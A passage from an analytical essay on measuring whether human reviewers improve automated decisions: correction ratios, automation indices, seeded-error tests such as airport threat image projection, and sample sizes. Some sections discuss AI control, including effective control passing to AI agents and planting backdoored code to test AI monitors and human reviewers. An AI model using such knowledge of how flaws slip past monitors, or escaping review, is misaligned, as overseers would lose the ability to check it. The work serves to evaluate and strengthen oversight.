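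If the result depends on surprise, running more scenarios with each crew cannot replace testing more crews. A valve stuck in every scenario, so the crews may have partly expected it after the first. With eight crews and four degrees of automation, only about two crews would have met the fault for the first time at each degree.

As automation increased, the operators reported worse cooperation with it and more difficulty following the procedure, and both trends were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning should have given these ratings more weight. The ratings do deserve more weight as evidence of how much control the operators felt they had, but they can't show that the crews performed worse.

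Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance and so could not test a trade-off. This objection is weaker, because half of the prediction concerns performance after a failure. A precise finding that professionals cope equally well with failures at every degree of automation would refute that half, whatever their routine performance.

Researchers have not settled what would refute the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning think that people who offer designers a general prediction have to show that it works in complex settings. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prediction applies to real workplaces, and one that a single flawed experiment cannot settle. A defender could add that automation only makes a bad outcome more likely, so some experiments will find no effect. That is reasonable, but unless the prediction includes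 how much more likely, no result could count against it. The 2014 analysis could not provide that figure because it used ranks and discarded effect sizes.

### How to test a claimed threshold

Suppose someone claims that doctors who are right less than 75% of the time on their own lose control of their decisions when they work with an aid. To test this, researchers would first have to define control. They might measure the share of seeded errors that a doctor corrects, counting only errors she could correct without the aid, and define losing control as correcting fewer than half. They should publish the measure and both cutoffs before collecting data, because otherwise they could try several cutoffs and report the one that worked. Ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Comparisons at neighbouring cutoffs include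 most of the same doctors, so the risk would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The claim then has to predict the results of people who were not in the original study. If the 75% came from mammogram readers at one hospital, the researchers should forecast the results of readers at other hospitals, then of doctors doing a different task, and then of doctors in their everyday work. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, offers a model for part of this sequence. It ran three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. In a workplace test, the errors should be rare and unannounced.

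If a simpler rule forecast the new doctors' results as accurately as the 75% rule, there would be no reason to think that the 75% rule describes a cause. The simplest such rule would predict that every doctor corrects the average share of errors. Another would predict from workload and ignore accuracy.

Even a rule that forecasts well may not mark a real threshold. Suppose the share of errors that doctors correct rises steadily with their unaided accuracy, from 30% among doctors who are right 60% of the time to 70% among those who are right 90% of the time. If the doctors are evenly spread over that range, those below 75% accuracy correct 40% of the errors on average and those above it correct 60%. That gap could be mistaken for a threshold, although the correction rates of doctors at 74% and 76% accuracy differ by less than three points. If there were a real threshold at 75%, correction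 rates would change suddenly there, and a model with a jump at that point would predict new doctors' correction rates better than a straight line or a gentle curve.

Measurement error can easily make such a jump look like a slope. If researchers estimate each doctor's accuracy from 100 cases, the estimate for a doctor whose true accuracy is 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so they will put many doctors on the wrong side of the threshold. With 1,000 cases per doctor, the margin falls to about 2.7 points.

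The boundary between analysing information and choosing actions can't pass this test as it stands. Degrees of automation are ranked without defined distances between them, so nobody can tell whether performance falls suddenly at that step or the step is just large.

Finally, researchers should report calibration, which is how closely the predicted values match the actual ones. A model can rank people correctly and still predict the wrong value for every one of them. The laboratory predictions of the human's share were in nearly the right order, but most were too low. If a hospital expects ten of its 50 doctors to fall below the standard and 25 do, its cutoff is in the wrong place, even if the model ranked those 25 lowest.

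### An index of automation

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a way to calculate how automation turns a system's failures into harm:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average loss when it does

Only the middle term depends on automation. In Srivastava and Sah's example, a lender processes 1,000 applications a month, its AI fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures get through and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% get through and it loses $225,000. Srivastava and Sah assumed both percentages to illustrate the method. Reviewers who stopped 85% of failures would do far better than the testers of Claude Code, who let most of the dangerous commands through.

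They measure automation with an index from 0 to 1, which is the highest of three scores:

- who decides (0 if a person does, 0.5 if a person approves, 1 if the system does);
- how hard the system is to override;
- how slowly people detect its failures.

They take the highest score because one weak point may be enough to let a failure through.

Their own examples do not follow this rule. In 2012, trading software at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah describe its execution of orders as fully autonomous, which should give an index of 1, but they use 0.9. They give the lender with human review an index of 0.1, although a system whose decisions a person approves should have at least 0.5. They also infer from Knight Capital's loss that the chance of a failure was about 98%. They calculated this by treating a single loss as an average over many deployments and using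 the index as the chance of harm.

The rule also assigns an index of 1 to any system that decides alone, whether or not its owner can stop it within seconds. The formula therefore predicts no benefit from adding a fast kill switch, although Srivastava and Sah recommend kill switches. Because all autonomous systems have the same index, the index cannot be used to find a threshold among them, even though Srivastava and Sah consider it most relevant to these systems.

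Srivastava and Sah do not test the prediction themselves, but they specify the data a test would need. They ask for more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them involving low automation, scored by experts who largely agree. They also ask for the number of systems in use and the number of failures people caught in time, because a list of disasters cannot show what share of failures led to disaster.

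Agreement between experts would not be enough to validate the scores. In a 1998 Halden experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six control-room scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of how many automatic devices had been active and for how long. They could not, and by changing the formula they could get almost any classification they liked. According to a US aviation report they quote, several airlines had similar trouble and gave up rigid levels of automation, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that do not fit on one scale.

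To be testable, the index would need a scoring guide that gives each system one definite value, and a formula that converts this value into the share of failures that get through. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether the relationship is a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a threshold. Researchers could then plant failures in systems they had already scored, predict what share would get through, and count how many did. The index would have to predict this share better than both the average of the three scores and the single question of whether a person must approve each action.

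### Control as a quantity of decisions

The other proposal, from Shu and Wei's *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), concerns whole organisations. They argue that AI can be dangerous without being wrong very often, because organisations will increasingly route decisions through whatever makes them fastest and most cheaply. They measure the control of a person, institution or AI system by multiplying four things: how many decisions it makes in a given time, their average impact, how widely they spread, and the share that can take effect without being substantively reversed from outside. They consider effective control to have passed to an AI when its product exceeds that of every person and institution, and it has some authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion.

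Nobody can calculate this threshold yet. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, and 90% take effect without real review, for a total of 900. A manager who makes five decisions a day, each with an impact of 100 and none subject to reversal, has a total of 500, so the agent is in control. If each of her decisions has an impact of 200 instead, her total is 1,000 and she is in control. Shu and Wei don't provide a unit of impact that would settle whether 100 or 200 is right. The share of decisions without substantive review is just as hard to measure, because the threshold is supposed to help determine whether people's review is real.

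They also list four predictions for organisations that make AI easier to use without strengthening the limits on its authority:

- AI will start a growing share of decisions, and people will intervene less in any real sense.
- It will become harder to trace outcomes back to an identifiable person.
- Work and trust will concentrate on a small number of AI systems.
- The risk of irreversible harm will rise faster than the error rate of individual actions would suggest.

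All four give a direction, but no amount or date. The first is nearly a truism, since people tend to use a tool more when it becomes easier to use. It is informative only in comparison with organisations that made AI equally easy to use but also strengthened the limits. Shu and Wei suggest measuring how often people override the AI, but overrides would also become rarer if the AI got better.

The prediction about irreversible harm could also come true simply because systems take more actions. If each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing such harm, the risk of at least one such harm is about 10% over 1,000 actions and about 63% over 10,000, even though the error rate stays the same. To support the idea that closely connected systems add a danger of their own, researchers would have to find more harm than this calculation predicts.

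Shu and Wei acknowledge that estimating the thresholds is work for later studies, and suggest simulation as one method. A simulation could locate the point at which control passes to the AI under their assumptions, but could not show that real organisations behave as assumed. To test that, they would need to replace "substantive" review with an observable measure, such as the share of seeded errors that staff stop, and predict a specific figure. They might predict, for example, that in the year after a company stops requiring approval for an agent's actions, this share will fall by at least 20 percentage points more than at similar companies that kept the requirement.

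## What the cases have in common, and what a threshold would need

The studies measured very different things, and few of them yield a cutoff that anyone could use:

| Case | Quantity measured | Needs a right answer? | Followed from accuracy? | Gives a cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit monitor | Errors with and without the aid | Yes | Partly; training also mattered | Rough: about one failure in five |
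| Pathologists | Right judgments turned wrong | Yes | Partly | No |
| Acceptance-rate formula | Share of advice followed | Only the aid's accuracy | Yes, by arithmetic | Yes, for harmful overriding only |
| Pooled studies of alerts | Benefit of having an aid | Yes | About a quarter of the variation | 65% to 70%, very uncertain |
| Heart sounds | Noticing that the aid had failed | Yes | No | No |
| Overlap model | Expected loss | Yes | Only together with shared evidence | Yes, if the overlap is known |
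| Human's share in a decision | Variation the machine does not explain | No | The order did, the size did not | No |
| Farm-service analysts | Effect of the agent's random preference | No | No | No |
| Colonoscopy | Detection without the aid | Yes | Not predictable from it | No |
| Bail judges | Misconduct compared with the algorithm's choices | Yes | No; elections also mattered | No |
| Coding agents | Planted dangerous commands refused | Yes | Not tested | No |
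| Control-room crews | Handling of a failure | Yes | Not tested | Proposed, unconfirmed |

The usable cutoffs all concern the accuracy of the final decisions, and none has come from measures of a person's influence or unaided skill. Cutoffs derived from arithmetic hold everywhere, while those estimated from experiments, such as the 70% cutoff, depend on the experimental conditions. People whose aids were equally accurate still behaved differently depending on their training, how many requests they had already approved, or how soon they faced re-election.

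The two measures that don't require a right answer both concern influence. They are the easiest to apply to decisions without an agreed answer, but they can't show whether a person's influence improved the decisions.

### How good a reviewer has to be

The aid's accuracy does determine how good a reviewer must be to improve on it. Suppose an aid is right with probability p. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its right answers. With her review, the accuracy is:

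p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if she corrects more errors, (1 − p)c, than she introduces, pf. Review therefore raises accuracy only if:

c/f > p/(1 − p)

| Aid's accuracy | Ratio c/f needed | Most right answers a reviewer can overturn if she corrects 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

The required ratio rises steeply as the aid improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. The two imagined doctors have equal reliance rates. The less skilled one corrects 35% of her aid's errors and overturns 7.5% of its right answers. Her ratio is 4.7, just enough for an aid that is right 80% of the time. The more skilled doctor has a ratio of 8, but she would need 19 because her aid is right 95% of the time.

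This condition is easy to overlook when planning a review process. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, sets thresholds for sending uncertain cases to people on the deliberate assumption that reviewers are always right. Review can then never lower accuracy, and the organisation only has to decide how much review to pay for.

The ratio also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly overturning a right answer does harm W, and correcting an error prevents harm M, the condition becomes:

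c/f > p/(1 − p) × W/M

Suppose a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, and an aid is correct on 99% of the mammograms it clears. A radiologist who overrules it on a cleared image either finds a missed cancer or recalls a healthy woman, so the unequal harms lower the ratio she needs from 99 to about 2. If she wrongly overrules a flag, she misses a cancer. If only 20% of the flags are right, accuracy alone would require a ratio of 0.25, but the unequal harms raise it to 12.5. The hospital therefore needs separate thresholds for flagged and cleared images.

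Review also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to review the output of software that reads figures from documents. In effect, review is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, accuracy must rise by more than two percentage points. Even a perfect reviewer could add only one point to software that is right 99% of the time. If an error costs $1,000, the gain only has to exceed 0.2 points.

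A reviewer who falls short of the required ratio overall may still exceed it on some cases, so it matters which cases she sees. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared ways of choosing cases when people could review only 5% to 50% of them. In one setting, choosing cases by both the stakes and what the human reader was likely to add did better than choosing by the stakes alone in at least 20 of 25 comparisons at every level of review.

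### Putting a price on agency

No such formula can set a threshold for agency. When the more skilled doctor has the final say, she gets about three fewer answers right in every 100 than her decision aid would alone. Whether that is too many depends on what the hospital wants from her.

If it values her influence over each patient's treatment, she must be free to change outcomes, and some of her changes will be wrong. If it mainly needs someone who can work when the system is down, it could let the aid decide most cases and have her practise by deciding the rest unaided, which might lead to fewer wrong decisions than the first option. If it wants her to feel that the decisions are hers, it may not have to give up any accuracy. The analysts' experience in the farming trial suggests that people can feel this way about work that an agent has largely steered.

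Someone has to choose between these aims and decide how many wrong decisions to accept for each. Patients suffer the consequences, so the hospital and its software supplier should not make this choice alone. A threshold might, for instance, require every doctor to decide a tenth of her cases without AI. An experiment could test whether a tenth is enough to preserve her skill, but not whether preserving it justifies the extra errors.

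Some people want a minimum human role however accurate the system is. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that a patient or clinician must always be able to have a professional review the AI's output before anyone acts on it. A system without this option fails the standard "regardless of the system's technical performance".

A good reason for such a rule is that accuracy is an average over many patients, and an individual may know something about her own case that isn't in the system's data. She may also want a person to hear her objection and take responsibility for the result. The rule adds few errors if few people use it. If patients request a review in 2% of cases, and review lowers accuracy in those cases from 95% to 92%, the rule adds six errors per 10,000 patients. It could prevent errors if patients mostly object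 with good reason.

People may also protect values that an accuracy score doesn't measure. In a field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) compared the decisions staff made using an algorithm with those the algorithm would have made alone at the same overall rate of investigation. The staff's decisions produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. The additional investigations that the algorithm alone would have triggered in the affected groups were not associated with a greater reduction in harm. This is a reason to keep people involved with that algorithm. A fairer algorithm would weaken that reason, but not the argument that someone should answer to the patient.

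The argument against a fixed minimum is that the reviewer's mistakes harm other people. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes critics who see little evidence that anyone can reliably combine people and systems to get better decisions than either makes alone. These critics add that developers often build such systems to outperform experts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's.

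This objection is much stronger against a duty to review every decision than against a right to request a review. In the example above, reviewing every decision would lose 300 right answers per 10,000 patients, compared with six if reviews happened only on request.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

To find out whether a reviewer meets the required ratio, an organisation has to estimate c and f. It can estimate c with seeded errors, and airports have done something similar for many years. *Threat image projection* inserts a fictional bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The system reveals that the threat was fake as soon as the screener presses a button to report it, and also reveals when she has missed one.

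*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for showing screeners fake threat images. Nothing may warn the screener that a fake image is coming, and threats must appear in varied positions. The system must keep each screener's results for at least a year, and the authorities must check that the library of images is up to date. When the system shows a prerecorded image of an entire bag, the same screener should not see it again within 12 months.

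Airports also set a threshold for the results. In the United States, screeners who detect less than a target percentage in a month, which is kept secret, must attend remedial training, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016). This threshold determines only who needs training, so a mistake does less harm than it would if the threshold determined whether human review counted as a safeguard.

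The best evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

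The scores therefore predict real detection to some extent, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the projected threats. One reason may be that some projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some images, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse.

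In a follow-up with 83 other screeners, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that threats were easier to detect when they lay at an odd angle to the other items. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the projected threats instead of 11.7%. This difference is small, but it does not account for implausible hiding places, which could have a larger effect.

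Seeding can also improve the performance it measures. People often miss things they rarely see, and fake threats make threats less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment, adding extra trials with known targets raised detection of the other targets from 68% to 76%. Telling students whether they had been right also improved their accuracy, but the extra trials helped even without this feedback. The paper also cites research in which detection rose more at airports that adopted threat image projection than at those that did not.

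When all the added targets were of one kind, such as a T, students got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often. Real weapons and AI errors are far more varied than two letters, so the effect may differ in practice. But a hospital that seeded only false alarms might train its doctors to look for false alarms without making them better at noticing what an aid had missed.

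### Seeding errors in an AI's output

The Spanish guide to the AI Act recommends keeping forced errors out of real work, but a hospital could reduce the risk by borrowing from the airport procedure and revealing each seeded error as soon as the doctor commits to an answer, before anyone treats the patient. Mixing in old cases whose outcomes are known would be safer still. US clinical laboratories already have to do something similar, testing samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

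The laboratory example comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues want AI companies to test their own staff in the same way. Companies increasingly use AI agents to do AI research, other AI systems to monitor those agents, and a few people to review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They also suggest giving managers deliberately flawed proposals for major decisions to see how often they reject them. They know of tests of the monitors but of no published test of the human reviewers.

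A combined score would reveal little about those reviewers. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. If a company planted flaws at random in the agents' work, almost none would reach a person, so the score would mostly reflect the monitors' performance. To measure the reviewers, the company would have to put some flaws directly into their queue.

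A good test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because someone who rejects everything catches every seeded error. The airport system that Buser and colleagues studied measured c but could not measure f, the false-alarm rate. Screeners also stop bags for other reasons, such as a bottle of water, and the system did not separate these stops from mistaken suspicions. Nobody could therefore calculate the ratio from its data.

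*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI systems four copies of each scientific paper, one clean and three with planted errors. The errors were of four types and ranged from subtle to blatant, and each altered copy contained only a few so that the papers stayed fairly realistic. Any serious error that a system reports in the clean copy may be a false alarm.

The result of a test that plants errors can depend on which errors are chosen. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different kinds of errors than AI systems do.

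A catch rate also depends on the test conditions, so one measured when reviewers have plenty of time should not serve as evidence about reviewers with a full queue. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial summaries for a wrong figure. It caught a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not involve people, but they also can't check a figure against a source they have no time to open.

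### How many seeded errors it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that a doctor catches at least 90% of errors. If her true rate were exactly 90%, her chance of catching all of n seeded errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29 (4.7%). So she must catch all 29 seeded errors to pass. If 2% of her cases contain a seeded error, the test takes 1,450 cases. If the hospital allows her one miss, it needs 46 seeded errors and 2,300 cases.

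Good reviewers would often fail the short test. A doctor who catches 95% of errors meets the standard but has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. Even one who catches 99% would fail about a quarter of the time. To give the 95% doctor an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need nearly 200 seeded errors, which would require nearly 10,000 cases.

Airports can reach such numbers. The screeners in Buser's study saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months. Ranking the screeners reliably still took many threat images, because some threats are much harder to see than others. On average, a screener had to see 125 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and 214 before 80% did. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% when a score has consequences for the individual. By the end of the study, reaching 80% took 324 images because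 screeners were catching so many of the threats.

A small review team would take much longer. If Anthropic's reviewers together read 50 transcripts a week and 2% contained a planted flaw, they would see one planted flaw a week. Even scoring the team as a whole would take 29 weeks.

The hospital also has to estimate f, the share of right answers the doctor overturns. If the aid is right 99% of the time and she catches 90% of its errors, she raises accuracy only if f is below about 0.9%. To show this with 95% confidence, she would have to judge about 330 correct outputs without rejecting any. She will see enough correct outputs in 1,450 cases, but someone has to confirm that they were correct.

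Counting overrides would take less work than running seeded tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI writes and tests, suggests comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. Over a long period, a lack of overrides is a sensible warning sign. But if a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, there is an 82% chance that it makes no error in 200 cases, and a perfect reviewer would then have nothing to override. The paper also recommends seeded tests, including some done without the machine's help to measure unaided skill separately.

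### What could undermine a cutoff

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test. US airports also used local role players to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. GAO reports that screeners did worse when a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports. Officials suspected that the original tests had not stayed secret, and staff at some airports had trouble finding role players whom the screeners would not recognise. At Buser's airport, scores on projected threats rose over four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. Replacing easy and familiar images helps, provided someone tracks the results. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results to the national database.

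Frequent tests can also mislead screeners. If every threat a screener sees is fake, she may assume that a suspicious bag is harmless once the system confirms that it planted nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend that airports keep running covert tests with real objects.

Attaching rewards or penalties to the score creates another problem, because a reviewer who loses her bonus for missing seeded errors, but not for rejecting good advice, will reject more advice, good and bad. Suppose her aid is right 95% of the time, and she corrects 70% of its errors and overturns 2% of its right answers. The joint accuracy is 96.6%. Under pressure to reach a 90% catch rate, she corrects 90% of the errors but also overturns 8% of the right answers, and joint accuracy falls to 91.9%. She passes the test, but her patients would be better off with the aid alone, whose accuracy is 95%. A quota for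 overrides would have the same effect more directly.

Speed targets discourage staff from overriding a system when doing so slows their work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that nobody's career should suffer for this delay. But an employer who measures cases per hour and seeded errors caught, but not correct answers overturned, gives staff a reason to quickly reject whatever looks doubtful.

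An average can hide a serious weakness. If nine in ten seeded errors are false alarms and the rest are omissions, a doctor who catches 98% of the false alarms but only 30% of the omissions scores 91% overall and passes. A team's average can also hide a member who catches almost nothing. Separate scores for each person and each type of error would reveal these weaknesses, but each score needs at least 29 seeded errors of its own.

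A result may also stop being valid when the aid changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people catch false matches from commercial face recognition software. Their success varied significantly between algorithms, even when the algorithms had similar error rates. If a police force switched to an equally accurate product, its reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of false matches, even with the same staff and procedures.

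If the new version is more accurate, the required ratio also rises. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the aid's errors and overturns 2% of its right answers has a ratio of 30. Her review improves the results of an aid that is right 95% of the time, but worsens those of a 99% accurate aid unless she changes how she works. At 20 cases a day, five days a week, a new test of 1,450 cases takes more than 14 weeks. If the supplier updates the aid every three months, it will have changed before the test is finished.
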